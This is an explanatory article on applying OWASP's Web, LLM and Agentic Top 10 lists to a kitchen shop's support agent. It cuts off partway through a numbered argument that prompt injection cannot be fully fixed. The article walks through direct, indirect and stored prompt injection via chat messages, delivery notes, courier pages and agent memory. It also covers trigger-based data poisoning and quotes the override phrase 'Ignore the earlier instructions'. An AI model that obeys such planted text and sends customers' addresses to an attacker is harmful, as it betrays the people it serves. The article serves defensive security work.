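# OWASP risk categories applied to applications built on language models: injection, disclosure and denial of service in agents

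## The OWASP lists and the parts of an application that uses a language model

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation and online community that publishes free guides and tools on software security. It is best known for its "Top 10" lists, which each rank the most serious risks to one kind of software. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, these lists have become a common baseline in security programs. The oldest, the Web Top 10, covers web applications, and its current edition dates from 2025. In 2023 OWASP began the LLM Top 10 for applications that contain a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. The current edition of that list came out in August 2026. OWASP added the Agentic Top 10 in December 2025 to cover agents, which are programs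 in which a model chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A tool is any function the application lets the model call, such as a database query, a web request or an email.

An agent usually has a web page in front of it and a database behind it, so all three lists apply to it. The lists were compiled differently, so a rank in one does not mean the same thing as a rank in another.

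### What a category is, and how OWASP compiles the web list

An OWASP category is a group of weaknesses from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue of software weaknesses that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. A weakness is a kind of mistake, and a vulnerability is an instance of it in a particular application. For example, if a shop's search box pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, a visitor who types a fragment of query language can read the whole customer table. That flaw in the shop's application is a vulnerability, and the weakness behind it is SQL injection, which has its own CWE number. The OWASP category Injection (A05:2025) contains 38 CWEs, ranging from SQL injection to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser.

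OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) gives two reasons for grouping CWEs into categories. Some weaknesses exist only in certain programming languages, so a list of ten single CWEs would be of no use to many developers. MITRE's CWE dictionary also often has several entries for what people commonly consider one flaw, so two testers may file the same finding under different numbers. The ten categories cover 248 of the 968 CWEs in the dictionary at the time, about 25 each, with a cap of 40 per category.

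| Rank | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken Access Control (A01:2025) | Users read or do things beyond their permissions. Now includes server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the server to send a web request of the attacker's choosing |
| 2 | Security Misconfiguration (A02:2025) | Unsafe settings |
| 3 | Software Supply Chain Failures (A03:2025) | Compromised dependencies, build systems or distribution channels |
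| 4 | Cryptographic Failures (A04:2025) | Missing or weak encryption, which often ends in exposed data |
| 5 | Injection (A05:2025) | Input reaches a component that takes it for a command |
| 6 | Insecure Design (A06:2025) | The plan lacks a control it needed, however good the code |
| 7 | Authentication Failures (A07:2025) | The application is wrong about who is logged in |
| 8 | Software or Data Integrity Failures (A08:2025) | The application trusts code or data without checking that nobody has altered it |
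| 9 | Security Logging & Alerting Failures (A09:2025) | Nobody records the attack, or nobody hears of it |
| 10 | Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions (A10:2025) | An error leaves the system in an unsafe state, for instance by letting a request through when a check crashes |

Disclosure and denial of service do not appear in the table. OWASP sorts CWEs into root causes and symptoms, and gives "Sensitive Data Exposure" and "Denial of Service" as examples of symptoms. It prefers to build its categories from root causes, because developers who know the cause know what to repair. A leak of customer records therefore goes under the weakness that allowed it, often in access control or cryptography. The LLM Top 10 does not follow this rule.

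To compile the web list, OWASP asked testing companies and other contributors how many applications they had tested and in how many they had found a weakness at least once, for each weakness and each year from 2021. The answers covered more than 2.8 million applications and 589 CWEs. OWASP uses them to compute prevalence, the share of applications with the weakness. It ignores how often the weakness recurs inside one application because human testers tend to report a repeated flaw once, while automated scanners report every instance. A count of instances would mostly depend on whether a person or a scanner did the testing.

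OWASP ranks categories by prevalence and by scores from CVE records, the public register of individual vulnerabilities in named products. For each weakness, it averages the records' scores for ease of exploitation and for technical impact. This is why Cryptographic Failures, with a prevalence of 3.80%, can rank three places below Broken Access Control, with 3.73%.

Only eight of the ten categories come from these data. The other two come from a survey of practitioners, because it can take years after a researcher first describes a new kind of flaw before anyone can test for it at scale. Survey voters again chose Security Logging & Alerting Failures, which OWASP expects always to be underrepresented in test data. They also voted overwhelmingly for Software Supply Chain Failures, which has the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for exploitation and impact. So the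 Web Top 10 mainly ranks flaws that scanners can already find, adjusted by the survey. This makes the list strong where scanners are good, but slow to reflect anything that a language model does.

### The list for applications with a language model

The LLM Top 10 is ranked mostly by votes and otherwise by a record of past incidents, so its ranks contain no estimate of how many applications have a given flaw. Its categories are also different in kind, each being a described risk with attack scenarios and mitigations, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes an appendix that then maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including CWE. The definitions in the table follow the accounts of the official document in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and in Invicti's article.

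| Rank | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026) | Confidential, personal or proprietary data gets out through an unauthorized channel |
| 3 | Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026) | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, and does damage with them |
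| 4 | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) | A third-party model, dataset or software package is not what it seems |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) | Someone corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves, or the model itself |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026) | Nothing limits the computation a user can trigger, so attackers can disrupt the service, run up its costs or copy the model |
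| 7 | Misinformation (LLM07:2026) | Wrong but credible output leads a person or a program to act on it |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) | Users extract text that the application shows the model and means to keep from them |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026) | Flaws in the similarity search that fetches documents for the model, such as results that cross from one customer's files to another's |
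| 10 | Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026) | The application passes the model's output unchecked to a browser, a database or a command line |

The numbers change with each edition, so a bare "LLM06" means little without its year.

The official OWASP document includes a diagram showing how the ten ranked risks are connected. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a practitioner's reading of that document in Chinese, describes the diagram as concentric rings, with entry points on the outer ring, amplifiers on the middle ring and three final impacts at the centre. The amplifiers are Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling. They do not usually start an attack, but they determine whether a successful injection only makes the model produce nonsense or leads to a data leak. OWASP draws the boundaries between the rings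 loosely. For example, a compromised tool, which belongs under Excessive Agency, can also be where an attack begins.

### Where the agentic list begins

The Agentic Top 10 concerns systems that, in the words of OWASP (2025), "plan, act, and make decisions across complex workflows".

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Hostile text replaces the agent's task with the attacker's |
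| Tool Misuse (ASI02) | The agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use |
| Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | Leaked credentials let the agent operate far outside its scope |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while it runs |
| Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | The agent writes and runs a command that gives an attacker the machine |
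| Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) | Planted data distorts the agent's behavior long afterwards |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) | Agents act on forged messages from other agents |
| Cascading Failures (ASI08) | One fault spreads and grows through connected systems |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) | A confident explanation gets a person to approve something harmful |
| Rogue Agents (ASI10) | The agent departs from its assigned purpose, and may conceal it |

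Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) launched the list in the post *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they insist that these risks are not theoretical. They name a case for six of the ten. For Agent Goal Hijack, for example, they cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts got an AI assistant to send data out silently. They describe the other four (Identity & Privilege Abuse, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation) without giving evidence.

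OWASP divides risks between its two AI lists according to the model's role. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads explain that the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application. "The moment that model becomes an actor", the risk moves to the agentic list. They identify an actor by the tools it can call, the memory it carries between sessions, and the downstream consequences it causes.

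The line between the two lists is hard to apply because many applications have tools but no lasting memory, and the leads' wording does not settle where those belong. Excessive Agency, third on the component list, is hardly conceivable without tools. Invicti reports that this entry and Unbounded Consumption both refer readers to the agentic list, and that OWASP considers neither list complete alone. For a moderately complex application, it is sensible to read both lists and to expect the same attack to appear twice, once as Prompt Injection and once as Agent Goal Hijack.

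### One request through a shop's support agent

Imagine a shop that sells kitchen goods and has put a support agent in a chat window on its website. The agent has three tools:

- **Order lookup** takes an order number and returns the record from the shop's database.
- **Web fetch** takes a web address and returns the text of the page. The shop added it so that the agent could read couriers' tracking pages.
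- **Email** takes a recipient, a subject and a body, and sends the message from the shop's own address.

The lookup tool logs in to the database with a single account that can read every order, which is careless. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that trains security testers, reports that the most common pattern in tests of real deployments is a tool with far more access than its feature needs. The agent has no memory from one chat to the next.

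A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 has not arrived. She asks where it is and whether the shop could email her the answer.

Before calling the model, the program around it combines her message with other text to form the context window, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The developer's instructions, often called the system prompt, come first and tell the model to be polite, keep to orders and products, and promise no refunds. Descriptions of the three tools and the arguments each expects come next, followed by a passage from the shop's delivery policy. The customer's message comes last. The shop does not intend customers to read the text before her message, which OWASP now calls hidden context. SC Media lists system prompts, developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information as examples.

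The model outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names the order lookup and gives 4417 as its argument. The model has no connection to the database, so the program reads the tool call, runs the query and adds the result to the context window. The result contains the item, the dispatch date, the customer's name and addresses, her delivery note, and a link to the courier's tracking page. The program then calls the model again with the whole context. The model outputs a tool call to fetch the link, and the program retrieves the page and adds its text, which lists the parcel as in a depot since Tuesday. On the third call to the model, it outputs a tool call to email the customer. On the fourth, it writes an ordinary reply, which the program passes to the chat window. The customer's browser renders the reply, including its bold type, its links and any image it refers to. Answering one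 question took four calls to the model, and each call after the first included all the text of the one before.

Each of those outputs went to a sink, a component that acts on what it receives. The lookup's argument went to the SQL engine that runs database queries, the link to an HTTP client (which requests web pages), the message to a mail server and the reply to a browser. Eric also counts the human reader as a sink, which is reasonable because a customer may well act on a false delivery date.

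It remains to mark who can put text where.

| Part | Who can place text in it |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The shop |
| Tool descriptions | The shop, or the supplier of any tool that the shop did not write |
| Delivery policy | The shop |
| Customer's message | Anyone who opens the chat window |
| Order record | Partly outsiders: whoever placed the order typed the name, the address and the delivery note |
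| Fetched page | Outsiders: the courier, and anyone who can get text onto the page |
| Tool calls | The model, under the influence of everything above |
| Rendered answer | The model, likewise |

HackerDNA advises testers to begin with such an inventory and to treat anything in the context window that an outsider can write to as a surface for injection. Here that means the customer's message, the order record and the fetched page. An attacker who types instructions into the chat window is attempting direct prompt injection, while one who leaves them in an order or on a web page, for the model to read while it serves someone else, is attempting indirect prompt injection. The order record is exposed even though customers mostly ask about their own orders, because a person who sends a gift writes the note that the recipient's chat will later load. The shop intended the fetch tool for courier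 pages, but nothing in the tool as described restricts it to them, so a customer can paste in any address and ask the agent to read the page.

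## How the web categories translate

Developers who know the Web Top 10 and have to secure an agent need to know which of its categories still apply, what the newer lists call them, and whether the usual fixes still work. The LLM Top 10 does not directly map its categories to those of the Web Top 10. Cyber Security News lists the Agentic Top 10 and CWE among the frameworks in the LLM Top 10's appendix, but not the Web Top 10. CWE numbers are therefore the best way to match categories across the lists, but the matches are unreliable because OWASP defines a category differently from list to list.

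### Causes and symptoms

A root cause is a developer's mistake, and a symptom is what people notice after someone exploits it. If the kitchen shop's customers find their addresses on a public website, the leak is the symptom. The cause might be an order page that never checks who is asking, or an unencrypted backup. OWASP acknowledges that the Top Ten has always mixed the two, as has the CWE catalogue, and says only that it is now more deliberate about the difference. Invicti's *OWASP Top 10* lists Injection as the only symptom category left in the 2025 edition.

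Denial of Service and Sensitive Data Exposure, the two symptoms OWASP names, once had their own categories on the web list. Denial of Service was ninth in 2004. Sensitive Data Exposure was third in 2017, and in 2021 OWASP moved it up to second and renamed it Cryptographic Failures, according to Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained*. The new name identifies a cause, but many leaks have nothing to do with encryption, and a good number of those now fall under Broken Access Control (A01:2025). That category includes CWE-200, Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor, according to MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*. MITRE also placed it there for the 2021 edition.

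Denial of service has no category in OWASP's 2025 web list. The general weakness behind it is CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption, in which a program does not control how much of a limited resource it hands out. According to MITRE's *CWE-400*, the only OWASP web category that contains this weakness is from 2004, though the weakness is often prevalent in AI and machine learning. MITRE discourages testers from filing individual vulnerabilities under CWE-400 because people tend to use it for anything that ends in resource exhaustion, whatever the mistake was. It recommends more specific numbers, such as CWE-770, Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling, but that weakness does not appear to belong to any 2025 category either. The closest match in the 2025 edition is a lack of application resilience, which appears in a "next steps" section on issues that just missed the list,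 according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*.

On the LLM Top 10, Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026) is plainly a symptom. Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026) is harder to classify. OWASP called it Model Denial of Service in 2023, which names a symptom, then renamed it for the 2025 edition. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* argues that attacks to disrupt the service, drain the operator's money or clone the model all depend on one class of vulnerability, in which the application lets users run the model to excess. That is one cause with three symptoms, and it is close to CWE-770. The same edition made the opposite change to Overreliance, the mistake of trusting a model too much, by renaming it Misinformation, which describes the model's output. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tests for agents,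 traces both changes. OWASP does not seem to have applied a consistent rule to the LLM list.

Symptom categories are still useful because symptoms are easy to test for. A tester can see that an address has leaked without knowing why. But someone must then find the cause before anyone can repair it. The distinction between symptom and cause is also not always clear. MITRE notes that resource exhaustion can count as a consequence or as an attack, depending on one's perspective.

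### Three kinds of translation

The web categories fall into three groups, depending on whether the fix that web developers already know still works in an agent. In the rest of this section, these groups are called a new path, a changed cause and a promoted symptom.

With a **new path**, the weakness and its fix stay the same, and only the attacker's route to the weakness is new. For example, someone could order a gift from the shop and put a browser script in the delivery note. When the recipient asks about the parcel, the model copies the note into its reply, the program passes the reply on unchecked, and the recipient's browser runs the script. This is ordinary cross-site scripting (CWE-79), caused by putting text into a page without encoding it, that is, without converting the characters that a browser would read as code. Encoding the reply stops the attack whatever the model writes.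 Developers who would never trust a form field may still trust their own model's output. Auth0's *Trusting AI Output* advises them to treat the model as an interpreter of untrusted user input.

With a **changed cause**, the harm looks familiar but the old repair no longer prevents it. Prompt injection is the most important case, as the next section explains. Stored data is another. Suppose the shop gives its agent a memory that carries notes from one chat to the next. Web developers protect stored data with a checksum or a signature, which detects changes made outside the application. But an attacker can tell the agent in a chat that the shop now sends a copy of every order confirmation to a certain address, and the agent saves this as a note with its own valid signature. A week later, the false note passes the signature check because nobody has altered it since the agent wrote it. The shop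 has to control who can cause the agent to write a memory, and record where each note came from.

A **promoted symptom** is a result that has its own category in the LLM list but is spread over several causes in the web list. Suppose a tester chatting with the shop's agent obtains another customer's address. The lookup tool may have returned the wrong order because its account can read all of them, or the developer may have pasted a real order into the instructions as an example of good formatting. The tester reports either one as Sensitive Information Disclosure, but the shop must fix the first by restricting what the tool can read and the second by deleting the order from the instructions. Such findings need sorting by cause before repairs begin.

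### From the web list to the newer lists

The table below starts from the ten web categories and gives CWE numbers as examples of the weaknesses that OWASP files under each. The numbers are good enough as a rough guide, but MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025* warns that OWASP's mappings include entries too general for this use. MITRE and OWASP intend to improve them.

| Web category | Example CWEs | LLM Top 10 | Agentic Top 10 | Kind of translation |
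|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken Access Control (A01:2025) | 200 exposure of sensitive information; 441 confused deputy; 862 missing authorization | Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026), as to permissions; Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026) | Tool Misuse (ASI02); Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | Changed cause; disclosure is a promoted symptom |
| Security Misconfiguration (A02:2025) | 260 password in a configuration file | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) | None of its own | New path |
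| Software Supply Chain Failures (A03:2025) | 1104 unmaintained third-party components | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | New path for packages; changed cause for models and tool descriptions |
| Cryptographic Failures (A04:2025) | 319 unencrypted transmission; 347 missing signature check | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026), in part | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07), in part | New path |
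| Injection (A05:2025) | 79 cross-site scripting; 89 SQL injection; 94 code injection | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026); Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01); Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | Changed cause for prompt injection; new path for output handling |
| Insecure Design (A06:2025) | 799 no control over how often a user can act | Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026), as to autonomy; Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026) | Cascading Failures (ASI08); Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) | New path; consumption is a promoted symptom that OWASP has since recast as a cause |
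| Authentication Failures (A07:2025) | 287 improper authentication; 306 no authentication for a critical function | None of its own | Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03); Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) | New path |
| Software or Data Integrity Failures (A08:2025) | 345 poor verification of data's origin; 494 code download without an integrity check | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) | Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) | Changed cause |
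| Security Logging & Alerting Failures (A09:2025) | 532 sensitive data in a log; 778 insufficient logging | None | None | New path |
| Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions (A10:2025) | 209 sensitive data in an error message; 636 failing open | None | Cascading Failures (ASI08), in part | New path |
| None | None | Misinformation (LLM07:2026) | Rogue Agents (ASI10) | No web counterpart |

Some of these placements are matters of judgement, so a mapping that others made by a different method is a useful comparison. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on web security in applications that contain a language model. They searched MITRE's catalogue for weaknesses related to the ten entries in the 2025 LLM Top 10, and matched each entry with a class of traditional web threat and, where they could, with CWE numbers. They argue that earlier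 surveys mostly treated the model as the final target, whereas in a web application it also passes traditional web attacks on to browsers and servers.

The two mappings agree on many points. Singh and colleagues also match Excessive Agency with missing authorization (CWE-862), for example, and Sensitive Information Disclosure with CWE-200. The largest difference is that their mapping starts from the LLM list, and nothing in it leads to Security Misconfiguration, Insecure Design, Security Logging & Alerting Failures or Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions. These four categories matter for agents because every agent has settings, a design, logs and errors, but a team that used only such a mapping could conclude that they don't.

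Singh and colleagues also group prompt injection with the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate privileges on their behalf. OWASP files that weakness (CWE-441) under Broken Access Control. The table follows OWASP because the two problems have separate fixes: a shop can cut back an agent's privileges without making the model any harder to mislead. The table puts cross-site scripting and SQL injection beside Improper Output Handling because they happen in the browser and the database, after the model has produced its text. Singh and colleagues list them under Prompt Injection, next to CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompt injection itself. CWE-1427 is not among the 38 weaknesses in OWASP's web category Injection.

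CWE numbers can be an unreliable way to match LLM entries to web categories, as the supply chain entry shows. Singh and colleagues match it with a threat class called software supply-chain compromise and give CWE-829 and CWE-494, but OWASP files both numbers under Software or Data Integrity Failures rather than its supply chain category. For Unbounded Consumption, Singh and colleagues choose CWE-400, which MITRE discourages using, and the more specific CWE-834, Excessive Iteration. CWE-770 would fit OWASP's definition better.

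Misinformation is the only one of their ten entries without a CWE number. They explain that it comes from how models generate text, not from a classical software flaw. That is right about the false sentence itself, since no faulty line of code makes a model invent a delivery date. But Respan summarises OWASP's concern as downstream trust in the output. If the shop's program cancels an order because the model wrote that the parcel was lost, the program's designer made a mistake, and Insecure Design is a reasonable category for it. Rogue Agents has even less of a counterpart, since the web list does not cover software that departs from its purpose without an attacker or a bug.

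### Eight web categories in an agent

Injection and Broken Access Control need their own sections. The other eight web categories also matter, and most of them apply to language model applications with the same fixes.

**Security Misconfiguration** rose from fifth place in 2021 to second in 2025. On average, 3.00% of the tested applications had at least one of its 16 CWEs. OWASP did not find the rise surprising, because applications' behavior increasingly depends on their settings. Agents depend on settings even more than most software does. Much of the shop's agent consists of settings, such as the developer's instructions, the list of tools, the account each tool uses and the sites the fetch tool may visit. If the developer turns on an option that displays every tool result in the chat window while building the agent, and forgets to turn it off, customers see raw order records, including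 any internal fields, without any attack. Hidden Context Exposure is in this row because a password in the system prompt is the same mistake as a password in a configuration file. The usual fixes are to review the settings before each release and keep secrets out of them.

**Software Supply Chain Failures** has only five CWEs and little data behind it, which OWASP attributes to the difficulty of testing. An agent adds suppliers that a scan of software packages will miss. The LLM Top 10 includes the makers of models, datasets and adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves. Respan notes that a model's documentation describes where the model came from but doesn't guarantee it, so signatures and file hashes are stronger evidence. These checks don't help much with a tool that runs on its supplier's server. If the shop connects its agent to a courier's booking tool,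 the tool's description goes into the context window on every request. The courier, or someone who has broken into the courier's systems, can rewrite that description without changing any file on the shop's side. The shop would have to store the description it approved and refuse to load a different one.

**Cryptographic Failures** carries over almost unchanged, but developers may not recognise the data that needs protecting. Many agents search documents using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Suppose the shop's agent searches past chats this way, and the shop sends the embeddings to a database over an unencrypted connection because they look like meaningless numbers. Singh and colleagues describe an attack in which an eavesdropper intercepts such search queries and reconstructs personal data from the embeddings.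 Encrypting the connection stops the eavesdropper, but someone with legitimate access to the database could still run the same reconstruction there, so the shop should guard the embeddings as carefully as the chats.

**Insecure Design** is a category OWASP introduced in 2021, and it has seen noticeable improvements since then, especially in threat modeling, in which developers work out what attackers might try before they build anything. Agents invite a new form of an old design error, which is to write a rule in the instructions when it belongs in code. Suppose the shop adds a refund tool and tells the model never to refund more than 50 dollars without asking a member of staff. The tool may be flawless and the instruction clear, but nothing stops a larger refund if a customer's story persuades the model to make one. According to Respan's description of OWASP's advice on Excessive Agency,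 fixed rules outside the model should check every privileged call, including its arguments, when it runs. The shop could do this with a few lines of code in the refund tool that reject anything over the limit.

**Authentication Failures** may be getting rarer on the web, which OWASP credits to standard login frameworks. A chat agent can undo this benefit if it doesn't use the website's login. The customer who asked about her kettle gave the agent only an order number, and anyone who had guessed or overheard it would have received the same service, because the model cannot verify what someone types. The shop could require a login before the chat opens and have the program, not the model, supply the customer's identity to the lookup tool. The tool would then return only her orders, whichever order the model requested. The same problem arises between agents when one accepts any message labeled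 as coming from the billing agent.

**Software or Data Integrity Failures** covers individual pieces of software or data, a lower level than the supply chain category. In the memory example, false data passed a check, and the same can happen with training data. Suppose the shop trains its model further on past chats that customers rated highly. An attacker holds many chats in which a certain rare phrase is always followed by a generous discount, and gives each one top marks. Respan points out that a model with a planted trigger like this works normally until the trigger appears, so routine testing finds nothing wrong. A hash of the training file confirms that it is the file the shop collected, but doesn't show that an attacker wrote part of it to plant the trigger. Someone has to check which outsiders can contribute to the data and how much influence each of them has.

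**Security Logging & Alerting Failures** has no counterpart on either AI list, yet it may be the category an agent's operator notices most after an incident. If the shop's agent emails an order record to a stranger, an ordinary web server log shows that a customer had a chat and that the server answered normally. To find out what happened, the shop needs to know what the model had read before it wrote the email, which tool results were in the context window and what arguments each tool call contained. Logging all this is also a risk, because the log then holds customers' names and addresses, and writing sensitive data to a log is itself a weakness in this category (CWE-532). OWASP adds that good logging without alerts has minimal value for spotting incidents. The shop could start with an alert for every email sent to an address that isn't on the customer's order.

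**Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions** is new in 2025 and groups 24 CWEs. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* gives as examples systems that "fail open", or grant access when they should deny it, and error messages that reveal sensitive information. The shop might install a filter that inspects each fetched page before the model reads it. If the program passes a page along uninspected when the filter times out, an attacker can bypass the filter by submitting a page long enough to cause a timeout. MITRE describes the same pattern in old network switches. Attackers flooded them with made-up addresses until the table that matched addresses to ports was full, and the switches then sent all traffic to every port, where anyone could read it.

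An agent can also respond to an error by making up an answer. When the order lookup fails, a conventional web page shows the error or a blank. A model that receives the error as text may instead write a reply with a plausible delivery date, and neither the customer nor the shop learns that the lookup failed. The program should catch the error before it reaches the model, stop, and tell the customer that the order system is down.

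## Injection when instructions and data share one channel

In an injection attack, the attacker supplies text that a program should only store, search for or display, and some component executes it as instructions. SQL injection and cross-site scripting both work this way, and web developers can prevent both by keeping data and instructions apart. Prompt injection resembles these attacks, but developers cannot prevent it the same way because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel.

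### How a parameterised query works

In a careless version of the kitchen shop's search box, the program builds its database query by inserting whatever the visitor typed between quotation marks in a string of SQL. The database engine receives a single string and can distinguish commands from values only by the quotation marks. If a visitor searches for a chef's knife, the engine takes the apostrophe for the end of the search term, cannot parse the rest, and returns an error. A visitor can retrieve the customer table by typing well-chosen SQL after the apostrophe.

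A parameterised query sends code and data separately. The program first sends the SQL, with a placeholder for the search term:

`SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = ?`

The engine parses this and determines what the query will do before it receives any visitor's text. The program then sends the search term, and the engine compares it with the product names. The engine treats an apostrophe, and any SQL that follows it, as more characters to compare. The developer doesn't have to guess what attackers might type, because the engine never parses the term.

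David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the flaw. A decade of breaches followed before better defaults made it rare. David C warns that generative AI could follow the same pattern, and that security staff who know SQL injection well may look for a fix that does not exist.

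### One stream of tokens

When the support agent looks up order 4417, the program can pass the number as a parameter, which makes the query safe from injection. But the program assembles the context window by joining text from the shop, the customer and outsiders into one string, the same unsafe method used for the search box.

The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a single table. The word "send" gets the same numbers whether the shop wrote it in the instructions or a stranger wrote it in a delivery note. The model then uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. As David C puts it, there is only ever "next token". The model never fixes the task before the data arrives, so there is nowhere to put a placeholder for the data.

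Most applications mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and many wrap fetched pages in tags. But these markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and an attacker may be able to imitate them. Even if the program strips imitations from incoming text, the genuine markers only make some outputs more likely than others and don't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the data.

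Even with perfect labels, an agent would still differ from a database in another way. A search term never has a legitimate reason to change what a query does, but text from outside has to change what an agent does. When a customer asks for an email, the agent should send one, and if the courier's page lists the parcel as back at the depot, the reply should explain how to collect it. The shop wants the page to inform the agent's actions without commanding them. Telling the two apart depends on what the text means, which a database engine never has to consider.

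### Attacks and errors that resemble it

OWASP's 2026 definition, as Infosecurity Magazine gives it, covers input from legitimate users as well as attackers, so prompt injection can happen by accident. Suppose a customer writes in a delivery note, "Ignore the earlier instructions and leave it with my neighbour." The customer means the instructions to the driver, but if the agent reads the note and stops following the shop's rules, that counts as prompt injection.

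Classic injection depends on a parser with a fixed grammar, so the same input has the same effect every time, and a tester can confirm that a repair works. A prompt injection succeeds with some probability, so text that fails several times may work on the next try. This gives defenders one advantage, because attackers will probably have to refine their text. David C advises operators to watch for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early.

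Jailbreaking is an attack on the rules that a model's maker trained into it, such as a refusal to help with weapons. A customer who gets bomb instructions from the shop's agent has jailbroken the model, while one who gets it to promise a forbidden refund has carried out a direct prompt injection. The techniques overlap, and *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) treats the two as one failure, using as evidence the strings of meaningless characters that get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Yet a model that resists every jailbreak can still be open to injection, because it has no trained rule against acts that are harmless in themselves, such as sending an email. Only the shop's developer can specify whether a particular email should go to a particular address.

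The model can also make an ordinary mistake without any injected text, such as misreading the record and giving the dispatch date as the delivery date. To tell a mistake from an injection, a tester can remove the suspect text from the context window and run the same request many times. If the error persists at the same rate, it is a mistake. The test works only if the shop kept a log of what the model had read.

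### Direct, indirect and stored injection

In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat window. The harm depends on what the agent can do that the attacker could not do alone. If the shop's tools showed a logged-in customer only her own orders, an attacker who took complete control of the conversation would gain little. But the shop's lookup tool can read every order, so direct injection puts other customers at risk.

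In an indirect injection, the attacker's text reaches the model while it is working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. Without touching the recruiter's system, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it. At the shop, the attacker might get a sentence onto the courier's tracking page. When a customer asks about her kettle, the fetch tool returns the page's text, including any white-on-white text, and the model reads it with her name and address already in its context window. According to Respan, OWASP now also counts images, audio tracks and the model's own intermediate reasoning as routes for such input. Attackers already use the method outside the laboratory. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found injected instructions on publicly accessible web pages.

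A stored injection stays in a place that the application reads again. On a small scale, a gift-giver's delivery note loads each time the recipient asks about the parcel. Memory makes the problem much worse. In the earlier example, an attacker used the chat window to plant a false note about order confirmations in the agent's memory, but a web page can plant one too. For example, the tracking page might contain a sentence, written like a shop policy, that gives an outside address for complaints about late parcels. The model saves this as a useful fact about the courier, and the attacker then deletes the sentence from the page. A week later another customer complains, and the agent forwards her message and her address to the attacker. A developer who examines that second chat finds the note in the agent's memory, but nothing suspicious in the customer's messages or the order record.

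Invicti points out that an injection of this kind persists after the session ends and affects every interaction that reads from the store. Deleting the false note may not be enough, because the model may have written other notes while the false one was in its context window. The shop can find those notes only if it recorded what was in the context window when the model wrote each one.

"Indirect" describes who delivers the injected text, and "stored" describes how long it lasts. The attack through the tracking page was both indirect and stored, while the note about order confirmations was stored but direct.

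### The argument that the model cannot be fully repaired

Most practitioners make the argument informally. In a ReversingLabs article, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo observes that because instructions and data share one channel, every mitigation lowers the probability of an attack without bringing it to zero. David C is a little more cautious and thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Pant, Lohani and Kumar have tried to prove this intuition formally.

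1. The model processes trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same way. The same word gets the same numbers wherever it comes from.
2. Nothing in the model's design enforces the difference. Position in the text and labels are only hints.
3. The decisions that matter for security come out of that shared computation. These include whether to refuse, whether to call a tool and whether to write to memory.
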